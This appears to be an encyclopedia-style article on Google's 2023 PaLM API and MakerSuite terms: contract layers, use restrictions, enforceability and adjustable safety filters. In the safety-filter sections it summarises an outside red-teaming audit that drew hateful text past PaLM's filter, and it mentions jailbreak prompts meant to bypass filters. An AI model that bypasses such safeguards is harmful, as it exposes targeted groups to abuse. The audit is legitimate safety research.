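# Google's PaLM API and MakerSuite Additional Terms of Service (2023)

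## The PaLM API, MakerSuite and the contract around them

The PaLM API and MakerSuite Additional Terms of Service (the Additional Terms) were part of the contract between Google and the outside developers who used its PaLM family of language models in 2023. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text in reply to an instruction, or prompt. Developers could use PaLM from their own software through the PaLM API, and they could write and test prompts in MakerSuite, a browser tool. Google's archive holds three versions of the Additional Terms, dated May 10, August 28 and September 20, 2023. Terms for Google's newer Gemini models later replaced them.

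### What Google offered

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another. With the PaLM API, a shop's website could send a customer's question to Google, which would run the model on its own computers and return the answer as text for the website to display. The contract calls such a website or application an API Client. The developer received a key, a string of characters that identified the caller, but never a copy of the model.

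When Google launched the service, *PaLM API & MakerSuite* (Huffman and Woodward, 2023) proposed it for chat, summaries and classification. The service also produced embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning so that software can search for similar texts. MakerSuite was for people who had not yet written any code. *Make with MakerSuite* (Thai, 2023) described its three kinds of prompt: free text, chat, and a "data prompt", in which the developer gives examples of the desired input and output. Once a prompt worked, the developer could export it as code.

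According to Google's developer guide *PaLM 2 models*, the text model accepted up to 8,196 tokens (words or pieces of words) and returned at most 1,024. It worked only in English and was limited to 90 requests a minute. Its knowledge stopped in mid-2021.

### Why such access comes with a contract

A model that can draft a wedding speech can also draft a phishing email, and it is hard to write software that allows only the first. *Structured access* (2022), a paper on offering AI models through controlled interfaces, argues that a company hosting its own model can handle some of these cases by setting rules, monitoring what users send, and blocking those who break the rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a longer list of a host's powers, including limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model. Once someone downloads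 the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the host loses all of these powers over that copy.

Google had reserved most of these powers before it offered PaLM. Its general contract for developer interfaces is the Google APIs Terms of Service (the API Terms), and the version last modified on November 9, 2021 applied throughout 2023 (Google, 2021). Section 2d lets Google limit requests and numbers of users at its sole discretion. Section 3a allows it to monitor use of an API, and to suspend a developer without notice if it reasonably believes that the developer has broken the terms. Under section 8a, it can end anyone's access at any time and for any reason.

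Contracts of this kind also protect the company that writes them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares five AI providers and describes such terms as a way both to inform users and to protect the provider if a user breaks them. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) is more critical, finding that all six consumer AI services it examined declined to guarantee the quality of their service while making users solely responsible for the output of a model they could neither inspect nor control.

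That study excluded business services and used documents from November 2025, so it is not direct evidence about the PaLM API. PaLM developers did at least get adjustable safety settings on the text model, but the API Terms follow much the same pattern. Google provided its APIs "as is" and, as far as the law permitted, capped its liability at whatever the developer had paid for the API in the previous six months, which was nothing for a developer using the free preview. Google could instead choose to limit its liability to supplying the API again.

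### From private preview to open sign-up

On March 14, 2023, Google gave selected developers access in a private preview, and Huffman and Woodward told everyone else to expect a waitlist. The first archived version of Google's *PaLM API and MakerSuite Additional Terms of Service* (2023) is dated May 10. On May 11, James and Tokumine (2023) announced in *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview* that developers in the United States could sign up for the public preview at no cost. The API now ran on PaLM 2.

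During the "public preview", developers could use the API only for personal or internal testing and prototyping. Google strictly prohibited "external or production use", which rules out offering an application to customers. The announcement seems slightly at odds with this restriction. In it, James and Tokumine named three companies that had used the API since March, including the restaurant chain Wendy's, which had used embeddings "so customers can place the correct order" by talking to the menu. They did not say whether customers were ordering this way yet, or under what agreement.

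On August 4, Google (2023) extended sign-up for MakerSuite to 179 countries and territories. By August 28, the service was in "limited general availability", according to Google's Additional Terms of that date. Developers could now run API Clients in production, though Google might enforce rate limits. On September 26, Thai announced the end of the waitlist in 179 countries and territories.

It is unclear what contract the private preview developers had. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* (2025) goes back only to May 10, 2023, and no earlier developer terms for the PaLM API have turned up. There may have been private agreements. Google had separate terms for companies that tested unreleased AI services on its cloud platform, which the opt-out form for Google Cloud's *Trusted Tester Program* cites by section number. The API Terms presumably applied in any case, because a developer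 agrees to them by using one of Google's APIs.

Readers could easily mistake two documents dated March 14, 2023, for the missing terms. One is Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), which lists forbidden conduct. It covers only Google services that refer to it, so whether it bound the first PaLM developers depends on documents that are not public. The other is a set of terms for Google's consumer AI services, which were covered by a different contract.

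### The layers of the contract

From May 10, developers had to accept both the API Terms and the Additional Terms, and the Additional Terms also required them to comply with the Prohibited Use Policy. Anyone who accepted on behalf of a company bound the company. The API Terms, which were sixteen months old when PaLM arrived, covered accounts, monitoring, liability and termination, and contained nothing specific to language models. The Additional Terms contained the rules specific to PaLM, such as those on competing models, safety filters and prompts.

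The API Terms open with a rule that if they conflict with the additional terms for a given API, the additional terms control for that conflict only. This could matter for the licence that developers grant Google. Section 5b of the API Terms lets Google use submitted content only to provide, secure and improve its APIs and related services. The Additional Terms of May 10 extend the licence to developing products and machine learning technologies. If the two conflict, the wider permission applies. The rule does not cover a conflict between the Additional Terms and the Prohibited Use Policy, and Google ranked neither above the other.

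Developers were responsible for their end users, the people who used their applications. Suppose a travel company put a PaLM chatbot on its website and a visitor used it to write scam messages. Section 2a of the API Terms required the company to make its visitors agree to obey the law and Google's terms, and the company could not knowingly enable them to violate either. If a victim sued Google, section 9c required the company to defend and indemnify Google, paying for its lawyers and any damages, to the extent that the case arose from the visitor's misuse.

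Section 9c does not include the qualification "knowingly", so a business that had taken every sensible precaution would still owe the indemnity, unless the applicable law forbade such a clause. It could owe the indemnity even without any misuse, because the section also covers claims arising from any content or data that the developer or its end users put into the API. Only businesses, not hobbyists, owed this indemnity. Google was not unusual in placing such risks on its users. Pandit and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 AI providers, by Edwards and colleagues, which found that the providers assigned the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content to the user unconditionally.

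Section 10a also lets Google change the terms on its own. Google posts notice of changes in the API's documentation, on its terms website or in the developer console, and advises developers to check the terms regularly, but it does not promise to write to them. Changes are never retroactive and take effect no sooner than 30 days after posting, except that changes addressing new functions or made for legal reasons apply immediately. Developers who disagree with a change should stop using the API, because continued use counts as acceptance.

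### The three versions of 2023

Google used this power twice before the end of September:

- May 10, 2023: the earliest version in the archive, for the public preview, with Google allowing only testing and prototyping.
- August 28, 2023: Google allowed production use under possible rate limits, and added restrictions (on medical uses, for instance) and a notice that human reviewers may read prompts and answers.
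- September 20, 2023: Google added one paragraph, on the data that developers upload to tune a model, and changed nothing else.

Each page shows when Google last modified it but gives no effective date, so the exact day a new rule took effect is uncertain. If Google posted the August version on the date shown, the new medical restriction would normally have applied from September 27 at the earliest, or immediately if Google made the change for legal reasons. The start date of the September paragraph, which covers tuning, is easier to estimate. Tuning means training a model further on a developer's own examples, and *Make with MakerSuite Part 2* (Bhatia, 2023) introduced it in MakerSuite on October 3, thirteen days after the change. The exception for new functions would explain why Google did not need to wait 30 days.

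### Vertex AI and the consumer services

In 2023, companies could also get PaLM through Vertex AI, the machine learning platform of Google Cloud, which rents computing to businesses. Huffman and Woodward recommended it to developers who needed enterprise support, stronger security and compliance, or a service level agreement, which is a commitment about how well a service will perform. Google Cloud's own agreements governed this access, and the Additional Terms did not apply.

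Google Cloud's preview terms, the *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2023), date back at least to April 24, sixteen days before the first archived terms for the PaLM API. Without written permission, customers could not use a preview product commercially or in production, or disclose its output to a third party. Google Cloud kept those restrictions in its May 11 version. On June 7, Yang (2023) announced in *Generative AI support on Vertex AI is now generally available* that the PaLM 2 text model had left the preview stage. The preview terms covered only products labeled as previews, so Cloud customers could apparently put PaLM into production almost twelve weeks before the Additional Terms of August 28 let other developers do so.

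Customers confused the two routes. In *Privacy of Data on LLM*, a thread on Google Cloud's community forum, one asked whether enabling Vertex AI meant granting the content licence in the PaLM API's terms. A community manager replied that the underlying model was the same but the terms were different, and that Google Cloud promised not to train models on customers' data without their permission or instruction. Google Cloud also undertook to cover certain claims against its customers, such as copyright claims over generated output, whereas a business using the PaLM API had to indemnify Google.

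Google kept this division after PaLM. Under the March 23, 2026 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), developers still accept the API Terms together with a second document, and Google still excludes direct use of its Cloud services. Vertex AI became part of a larger product in April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

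Google's consumer terms have a confusingly similar title, *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023). They are the first of two March 14 documents that a search for "Google generative AI terms" is likely to return. They required users to accept the general Google Terms of Service, which cover products such as Search and Maps, and did not involve the API Terms. The consumer terms and the PaLM API shared the Prohibited Use Policy, so the same conduct was forbidden to someone trying out a consumer AI feature and to a company building a product. Google retired the consumer terms on May 22, 2024, except for business partners whose signed agreements refer to them.

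It is still hard to tell which Google document governs which product. When Davidson and colleagues collected providers' terms in November 2025, they found Google's substantially harder to assemble than Anthropic's. For Gemini, they found only the general Prohibited Use Policy and no policy specific to the product. They suspected this was because Google has so many products.

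## What developers were forbidden to do

Each of the three documents in the PaLM contract had its own list of prohibitions. The Additional Terms listed the ones Google wrote specifically for PaLM. Google revised several of these on August 28, 2023, when it began to allow production use, and the September version left them unchanged.

### Restrictions specific to PaLM

| Subject | May 10, 2023 | August 28, 2023 |
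|---|---|---|
| Production use | Banned: personal or internal testing only | Allowed, under possible rate limits |
| Minors | Adult users only; no services directed to children | No application directed towards under-18s or likely to attract them |
| Regions | Testing only within an available region | The developer and the application's users must both be in an available region |
| Models that compete with the PaLM API or MakerSuite | Banned | Same wording |
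| Extracting or replicating the model, including its weights | Banned | Same wording |
| Powering another API | No specific rule | Banned |
| Medicine | Disclaimer only | Disclaimer, plus a ban on clinical use and medical advice |

Both versions required developers to be at least 18, but the rule about their users changed. In May, Google told developers to let only adults into their applications, and separately barred services "directed to children" under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a US law that covers children under 13. In August, Google replaced both instructions with a rule based on an application's likely audience. A website likely to attract minors could then break the rule before any had used it, but a single 17-year-old intern using an accountancy tool would probably no longer put the tool's developer in breach.

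At first, Google addressed medical use only in a disclaimer, which said that developers should not rely on the API for medical, legal or financial advice. Such a disclaimer protects Google if the advice is bad, but it does not stop anyone from building a medical product. In August, Google kept the disclaimer and also banned developers from using the API in clinical practice, to give medical advice, or in any way that a medical device regulator oversees or must approve. Google added no such ban for law or finance.

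The May restrictions also barred developers from submitting sensitive or personal information, including names and birth dates. In August, Google shortened this rule and moved it to the paragraph on data.

### Restrictions on all Google APIs

Section 4a of the API Terms applies to PaLM and Google's other developer interfaces. Developers may not sublicense an API, reverse engineer it, spread malware through it, use it for unlawful gambling, or use it to process data controlled under US arms-export rules. They also may not use an API where its use or failure "could lead to death, personal injury, or environmental damage", and Google gives nuclear facilities, air traffic control and life support as examples. Organisations subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, need Google's written consent before sending it protected health information.

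An older rule, section 5e, is poorly suited to language models. It bars developers from making permanent copies of content returned from an API, modifying it or distributing it, unless the content's owner or the law permits this. The rule makes sense for a service that returns other people's photographs, but applied literally to PaLM, it could stop a shop from saving a product description the model had written. Google is unlikely to have intended this, since the Additional Terms advised developers to use discretion before "publishing" output, which implies that they could publish it. However, the 2023 terms did not identify the owner of generated text.

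### The Prohibited Use Policy

Google arranged the policy of March 14, 2023 under three heads:

- **Dangerous, illegal or malicious activity.** This includes child sexual abuse material, illegal drugs, terrorism, phishing, harassment, promoting self-harm and tracking people without their consent, as well as getting around safety filters.
- **Content intended to mislead.** Examples are passing off generated text as human work in order to deceive, impersonating someone, and making misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health or law.
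- **Sexually explicit content.** Google names pornography and sexual chatbots.

Google prohibited "making automated decisions" in domains that affect people's rights or well-being, such as employment, housing and insurance, but oddly listed this rule under misleading content. An automated loan refusal doesn't necessarily mislead anyone, so the rule covers very little if the heading limits it. Read on its own, the rule forbids even an automated decision to grant a loan. Google did not mention whether human review would make a difference.

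In the rewrite of December 17, 2024, Google moved the rule on automated decisions to the section on dangerous or illegal activity and narrowed it. The rule now covers an automated decision only if it materially harms someone's rights, no human supervises it, and it falls in a high-risk field such as employment or finance. A bank that lets a model approve small loans and sends every other application to a clerk would have violated the 2023 rule, read on its own, but seems to comply with the 2024 version.

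This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement in its announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, that the update "does not introduce any new policies" and leaves enforcement unchanged. Google may always have applied the old rule narrowly, but developers could not have known that from the text.

The exceptions also changed, as the same announcement acknowledges. The 2023 terms had only one, which allowed sexual content created for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes. Since the rewrite, Google "may make exceptions" to any of the rules on similar grounds, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. A historian who wants to reproduce terrorist propaganda can now argue for an exception, but a novelist writing a sex scene is arguably worse off, because an exemption that was automatic is now at Google's discretion.

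Google also added explicit bans on non-consensual intimate imagery and misleading claims about democratic processes. It removed a very broad ban on content with "unfair or adverse impacts on people". By then the Gemini terms had replaced PaLM's, so developers using PaLM under the 2023 terms were bound by the older policy.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a company builds a homework helper for 15-year-olds. In May it could not release the product or try it out in a classroom, because only adults could use it, though its own staff could test a prototype. In August the general ban on production was gone, but the product was still not allowed because it was directed towards minors. It is less clear whether an essay-feedback tool for first-year university students, a few of them 17, would have been allowed. Google did not explain what counted as "likely to be accessed" by minors, or whether an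 age check at sign-up would help.

In May, a symptom checker, which asks users what is wrong and suggests possible causes, could exist only as an internal prototype. Staff would have had to make up patients because the terms banned personal information. From August, the ban on medical advice ruled the product out. It is less clear whether that ban covered an app that explains what a blood test measures. Google kept a disclaimer that content on medical topics is "for informational purposes only", which suggests that some of it was acceptable, but did not define the difference between information and advice. The rule on death and injury might have covered the symptom checker in either month, because a missed heart attack can kill, although the rule's example of air traffic control is rather different.

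In May, the API Terms already prohibited firms from reselling access to PaLM through their own APIs, by banning sublicensing and any product for third parties that "functions substantially the same" as Google's API. The August clause also covers APIs that do something very different from PaLM, such as one that uses PaLM to give online shops a mood score for each customer review. Read literally, it might even cover a phone app that reaches its own company's server through a private API. Google presumably did not mean that, because the same sentence allows services offered directly to end users.

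The terms are least clear about a text classifier trained on PaLM's outputs. A shop might have PaLM label 10,000 reviews as praise or complaint, train a small model on the labels, and then no longer need PaLM. Both versions banned developing models that "compete with" the PaLM API or MakerSuite, but neither banned training on outputs as such. The shop does not offer its model to anyone else, which suggests that it is not competing, but Google had promoted PaLM for classification, and the new model replaces PaLM for that job. In May it was also unclear whether running the classifier on a live website counted as "production use" of an API that had only supplied the labels. A general chatbot trained on millions of PaLM answers would be a much clearer case because it would compete with PaLM, and building it might also count as an attempt to "replicate" the model.

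### How Google enforces the rules

Under section 3a of the API Terms, developers may not interfere with Google's monitoring, which may include opening and using their applications. Google may still suspend access without notice if it fails to act at first. Neither the API Terms nor the Additional Terms of 2023 provided for an appeal.

Google describes a more gradual process on a 2026 help page about the Prohibited Use Policy. Automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, including attempts to circumvent safety protections. Google notifies users when it confirms a violation, and after repeated violations it may restrict their use of its AI products or their whole Google account. Users can appeal through a link in the notice. The page covers Google's generative AI products in general, so it is uncertain how much of this process applies to developers with an API key.

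There is little evidence of enforcement in PaLM's time. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, reports that Google disclosed having taken no enforcement action under its Prohibited Use Policy. Google may have dealt with abuse under other terms, or it may not have counted blocked prompts as enforcement. Of 14 developers that supplied transparency reports, only 10 gave some high-level detail on enforcement and only eight disclosed whether users could appeal. In November 2025, Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six providers of consumer services they studied explained which violations would lead to suspension and which to termination.

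### How the rules compare with other developers'

Klyman looked for binding use restrictions in developers' terms of service, the licences of their main models, and documents that these referred to. He examined 30 developers' policies line by line and recorded a prohibition only if its wording nearly matched that of a category. This produced 127 categories. He last updated his table of policies in April 2024, so he studied the same version of Google's policy that PaLM developers had to follow.

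Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each explicitly banned in 26 policies. Privacy, discrimination and harm to children followed with 21 each. Far fewer developers restricted political content (nine), medical advice (eight) or weapons (seven), and Google did not explicitly ban political content or weapons. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibitions, compared with an average of 20 for developers that kept their model weights private.

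Google's ban on competing models was ordinary. Sixteen of the 30 developers, including Google, prohibited building a competing service. Another six prohibited training on their models' outputs, and eight had neither ban. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most commercial APIs still forbid using outputs to train competing models.

These counts measure a policy's level of detail better than they measure how much it forbids. A short ban on "illegal activities" may cover as much conduct as a page-long list of named crimes. Klyman also treated the Prohibited Use Policy as Google's acceptable use policy, but the clinical ban was in a different document.

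Davidson and colleagues sorted five providers' terms from November 2025 into 15 categories and found that Google had rules in 10 of them, while Anthropic had rules in all 15. They called Google's terms "broad, vague, and light touch". Their table lists no Google rule on privacy, which looks like a mistake, because Google's December 2024 policy expressly prohibits content that violates people's privacy.

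Klyman warns that strict bans can block useful work, such as services that reduce harm to drug users. Google was one of five developers he names as restricting content about illegal drugs. The public-benefit exception that Google introduced later that year might help such a service, if Google chose to apply it.

### Whether a court would uphold the restrictions

Google could cut off a developer who broke the rules. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that its chances of winning damages or a court order are much less certain. Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI company that had gone to court to enforce such terms. Their examples include the ban on competing models in Google's Gemini terms, which has almost the same wording as the ban in the PaLM terms.

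The argument starts with copyright. A software company can usually sue a customer who breaks its licence because the customer is copying something the company owns. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, so a model's output probably has no copyright owner. The weights probably have none either, since an automated training process sets them and they are purely functional.

That leaves a claim for breach of contract under state law. But the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and it can do so even for material that copyright does not protect. Courts disagree on how far this preemption extends. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced a contract restricting the use of a database, reasoning that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Genius,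 a song lyrics website, claimed that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions, but in 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted the claim. Henderson and Lemley consider training on a model's outputs to be almost the same situation. A developer could therefore use Google's victory to challenge its ban on competing models.

The API Terms send disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California. In May 2024, Judge Alsup of the federal court for the Northern District of California, which includes that county, rejected an attempt by X, formerly Twitter, to use its terms against a company that collected public posts. He held that X was trying to create a private copyright system in material it did not own. Other judges in the district do not have to follow his ruling, but it is not a promising precedent for Google.

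Henderson and Lemley add that a court might refuse to enforce a ban on competition on antitrust or public policy grounds. They also point out that a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so if a PaLM developer posted outputs online, a rival who had never accepted Google's terms could train on them.

Henderson and Lemley think that rules against harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable, because a rule such as a ban on impersonation protects something other than control over copying. By that reasoning, much of the Prohibited Use Policy is more likely to be enforceable than the ban on competing models. The clinical ban might be enforceable too, although Henderson and Lemley suggest that blanket bans on medical diagnostics could be socially harmful if they became widespread. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The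 Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, are less inclined to treat such terms as ineffective. They argue that the terms have far-reaching implications for US law even though very few users read them.

The providers' best reply is that developers using the PaLM API had accepted a contract and used a key that Google issued, unlike strangers collecting text from a public website. Judge Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a negotiated contract between sophisticated parties. Google's terms fall somewhere between the two, since many of its customers were businesses but could not negotiate the terms.

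Providers can also still rely on *ProCD*. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) cites it to argue that a developer who trains a commercial model on research-only data is liable for breach of contract, whether or not copyright protects the data. The paper is about AI companies as defendants, but the same reasoning would help them as plaintiffs. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) makes the policy argument that if copyright overrides contracts and AI training is fair use, website owners will have a reason to hide their content behind log-ins. This argument is less persuasive for PaLM, which was already behind a log-in.

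A provider that hosts its own model may seldom need to go to court to enforce its terms. Henderson and Lemley accept that it can revoke access, and that business customers may obey even doubtful terms to avoid a lawsuit. These deterrents work less well against someone who is prepared to lose an account, and closing the account does not recover the outputs. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to improve their own models.

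## The safety filters and developers' duties towards them

Developers who obeyed every restriction could still get no answer from PaLM, because Google also ran a safety filter on the text. They could loosen most of this filter, within limits set by the Additional Terms.

### How the filter worked

Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for PaLM developers, lists six adjustable categories of harm on the text service:

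| Category | What it covered | Default in the guide's table |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Negative or harmful comments about identity or protected attributes | Block most |
| Toxic | Rude, disrespectful or profane content | Block most |
| Sexual | References to sexual acts, or other lewd content | Block some |
| Violent | Violence against people, or gore | Block some |
| Medical | Content related to medical topics | Block some |
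| Dangerous | Content that promotes or enables harmful acts | Block some |

With each request, a developer could send a threshold for each category, and the default applied to any category left out. A classifier, a program that sorts text into classes, then rated the text in every category as having a negligible, low, medium or high probability of being unsafe. There were four thresholds:

- "Block most" withheld text with a low, medium or high rating.
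- "Block some" withheld medium and high.
- "Block few" withheld only high.
- "Block none", or BLOCK_NONE in code, withheld nothing.

If the text reached the threshold in any category, the API withheld it and returned a reason. When the reason was safety, the developer also received the ratings and the settings behind the decision.

Google's guide is inconsistent about the filter's defaults. According to its introduction, the filter blocked content rated medium or high in all six categories, but according to its table, it also blocked derogatory and toxic content rated low. A line of dialogue with one mild swear word might pass under the introduction's defaults but not the table's. Developers could avoid the problem by setting every threshold themselves.

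Google also defined the medical category in two ways. The guide's definition is broad enough to include a quiz about the bones of the hand, but Google (2025) describes the category in its code library as content that "promotes unchecked medical advice".

Some protections were not adjustable. Google always blocked content that endangered children, even if a developer had chosen BLOCK_NONE in all six categories.

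### Why probability differs from severity

The ratings measured how likely a text was to be unsafe, not how much harm it could do. Google gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might be rated more likely to be unsafe, although a reader might well find the second more severe.

Suppose the classifier gave the punch a medium probability of being unsafe and the slashing a low one. "Block some" would then block the punch and allow the slashing. A developer who wanted fist fights without gore could not get this by changing the threshold, because a looser setting allows text rated more likely to be unsafe, whether the violence is mild or extreme. Google therefore told developers to test their settings carefully.

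Google Cloud later added a severity score alongside the probability score. According to *Safety and content filters*, Google's guide to Gemini on that platform, the filter uses both scores by default and blocks text if either one reaches the threshold. The Gemini API still uses probability alone, and its guide still includes the two robot sentences.

### An invented example

Suppose a screenwriting tool prompts PaLM to write a scene in which a gangster swears at a rival and cuts him with a broken bottle. The ratings below are invented, but the defaults come from the guide's table.

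| Category | Rating | Default | Result | New threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Low | Block most | Blocked | Block some | Passes |
| Violent | Medium | Block some | Blocked | Block few | Passes |
| The other four | Negligible | Unchanged | Passes | Unchanged | Passes |

The developer has to change both thresholds, because a block in either category withholds the whole scene. If the guide's introduction is right about the defaults, changing only the violence threshold would be enough.

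Google's guide lists a screenplay writer as an example of an application that may need flexible settings. It suggests adjusting the violent, sexual, medical and dangerous categories, but not the toxic one.

### Outside tests of PaLM 2's filter

No known outside study measures the filter at its default settings. The closest is *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2023), which tried to elicit hateful text about 1,266 national, ethnic and religious groups with all six categories at the looser "Block few" setting. A large amount of hateful text, including calls for extermination, got through because the classifier had not rated it high in any category.

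The filter also protected some groups better than others. It blocked 23.8% of initial requests for hateful text about religious groups, but only 10.75% of those about nationalities and 5.41% of those about ethnic groups.

The default settings would have blocked more. In 19 of the examples that Dutta and colleagues print with ratings, the rating for derogatory content is low or medium. The defaults listed in the table in Google's guide would have blocked all 19, while those given in the guide's introduction would have let four through. The researchers selected the examples from text that had already passed a looser filter, so these counts are not an error rate, but they do show that the inconsistency in the guide could matter.

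Dutta and colleagues told Google about the problems and report that it has since strengthened its protections. They also praised Google's adjustable settings and visible ratings, which made much of the audit possible.

### What the filter clause required

In the Additional Terms of May 10, 2023, Google told developers not to "attempt to bypass these protective measures". It did not define bypassing, and its API offered a BLOCK_NONE setting that let developers turn off all blocking in a category with a line of code.

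Using BLOCK_NONE probably did not count as bypassing, since the next sentence of the clause allows developers to lower the safety settings in some circumstances, which would make little sense if lowering them were already forbidden. Bypassing more likely meant getting text past a filter that was still on, for instance by disguising a request, or getting around the fixed protections for children. Google's current guide for Gemini supports this reading by describing jailbreak prompts as ones "designed to bypass safety filters". The Prohibited Use Policy separately banned circumventing safety filters.

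Developers "should only lower safety settings if necessary and appropriate" for their use case. "Should" is weaker than the "may not" in the rule against bypassing, so a developer could argue that this was only advice. But Google could suspend access without going to court, so relying on that argument would have been risky.

Google did not define "necessary and appropriate" either, but the guide gives some indication by advising developers to change the settings only if their application "consistently" requires it. One blocked scene would probably not justify loosening the filter for every user of the screenwriting tool. Because thresholds applied to individual requests, the developer could loosen them only for fight scenes.

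Another of Google's examples is a tool for detecting toxic comments. A strict filter would block the abusive comments that such a tool needs to label. Even BLOCK_NONE might be necessary there, and it would probably be appropriate if the tool's users saw only the labels.

The clause also made applications with less restrictive settings subject to "Google's review and approval" once the public preview ended. Google did not explain how to apply, what standard it would use, or whether an application could keep running during the review. It also did not specify what "less restrictive" was measured against, though it presumably meant the defaults.

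### The review that Google promised

The public preview had ended by August 28, 2023, when Google allowed production use. Under the May terms, reviews should have started then, but Google's new terms of that date postponed them until the end of the next release stage, limited general availability. Developers could therefore release an application with loosened filters to customers before any review was due.

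Google left the clause alone in September and then weakened it:

| Version of the terms | Choice of settings | Google's review |
|---|---|---|
| May 10, 2023 | Lower only if "necessary and appropriate" | Will follow the public preview |
| August 28 and September 20, 2023 | Same | Will follow limited general availability |
| February 15, 2024 (Gemini terms) | Same | May take place |
| May 20, 2025 | Same | May take place |
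| March 23, 2026 | Developers are responsible for determining the settings | May take place |

The exact dates of the last two changes are uncertain. Google's archive also lists a version from December 13, 2023, which could have been the first to replace "will" with "may". It lists three more from autumn 2025, any of which could have introduced the sentence about responsibility. The 2026 terms still ban bypassing the protections.

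There is no public evidence that Google reviewed any application under the PaLM terms, though it may have done so privately. By February 2024, Google no longer promised to review applications.

Developers using Gemini were unsure what the clause meant. In *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a game with AI-written dialogue asked what counted as "necessary and appropriate". He worried that a few players typing forbidden prompts could get his game banned without warning. Another user doubted that Google would ever define the phrase exactly, and thought the company asked for a justification only when a developer chose BLOCK_NONE.

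Even that requirement seems to have applied only on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's separate service for accessing the models. According to an error message quoted in the thread, developers could get access to BLOCK_NONE there either through approval from a Google account team or by switching to monthly invoiced billing. The game's developer found that invoiced billing required a business at least a year old that expected to spend at least $40,000 a year on Google Cloud. In *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help*, another forum thread, a developer wrote that BLOCK_NONE needed no approval in Google AI Studio, the renamed MakerSuite.

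These reports come from Gemini users, so they are weak evidence about PaLM. But they suggest that when Google controlled access to BLOCK_NONE, it considered the customer's account or billing arrangements at least as much as the application.

In *Need clarification in latest email about upcoming changes to "Abuse Monitoring"*, a developer reported an email from Google about monitoring changes that would take effect on December 13, 2024, and asked whether interactive fiction would have to move to another provider. The developer guessed that, at worst, Google would send a warning and the settings could be tightened. Such monitoring can detect misuse whatever an application's settings, but only after it has happened.

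### Filters that are off by default

Google lowered the default filter settings for two updated Gemini 1.5 models on September 24, 2024, while the contract still advised developers not to lower the filters without good reason. *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced the change. Willison (2024), in *Updated production-ready Gemini models*, welcomed it and quoted Google's explanation that the filters would stay off unless developers turned them on, which left each developer to choose suitable settings.

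The documentation was again inconsistent. In a later version of its Gemini guide, Google wrote that the filters blocked content rated medium or high by default, but further down the page it wrote that the default for newer stable models was "Block none".

Google's current *Safety settings* guide for the Gemini API lists "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. The adjustable categories are now harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreak prompts. There is no longer a medical category, although the contract still bans medical advice. Google continues to block content that endangers children, whatever the settings.

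In 2023, a developer who left the settings alone kept the filters that Google recommended. Under the 2026 terms, a developer who does the same on a new model has the adjustable filters turned off by default and is responsible for that choice. It is also now unclear when the review clause applies. If "less restrictive" means looser than the default, no setting on these models qualifies, because the default is already "Off". If it means looser than some other standard, Google has not identified that standard.

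Google's reason for the new default is "the model's inherent safety". A model trained to decline harmful requests may refuse to write a threat even when no filter checks its answer. The guide claims this default "covers most use cases" but gives no figures.

Some evidence suggests that the old defaults interfered with legitimate work. In *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*, a second developer complained that the filter rated flirting as high for sexual content, and expected to have to drop romance stories unless that filter could be turned off. *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (2024) tested whether models could judge the mood of a text. Gemini Pro's default filters censored some responses, which the researchers had to leave out of the results. Sentiment analysis is a fairly harmless task, though a few of those texts may have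 deserved a block.

Developers also had difficulty choosing thresholds because the ratings could change. On Google Cloud's community forum, a user called ChrisMICDUP reported sending the same abusive message, which included a threat to kill, to two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The older version's filter rated the message high for harassment and dangerous content, while the newer version's filter rated it low for harassment and negligible for dangerous content. A reply explained that Google may change the filters when it releases a new model version. A threshold that a developer had tested could therefore stop working after an upgrade.

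The best argument against the new default comes from Google. Google Cloud describes its content filters as working "independently from Gemini models as part of a layered defense" against people trying to jailbreak them. A second layer is most useful when the first fails, and Google Cloud acknowledges in its guide that its models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. Yet these filters, too, are off by default. Developers can turn them on, but those who never open the settings are probably also the least likely to have built their own protections.

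Inherent safety is therefore a better argument for loosening the filters than for switching them off. Google could have made "Block few" the default, which would have kept a second check on the clearest cases while blocking much less legitimate text. The PaLM audit weakens the case for this default because the setting let through a lot of extreme hatred. However, the audit tested an older classifier, and Google has not published a comparable test of the current one.

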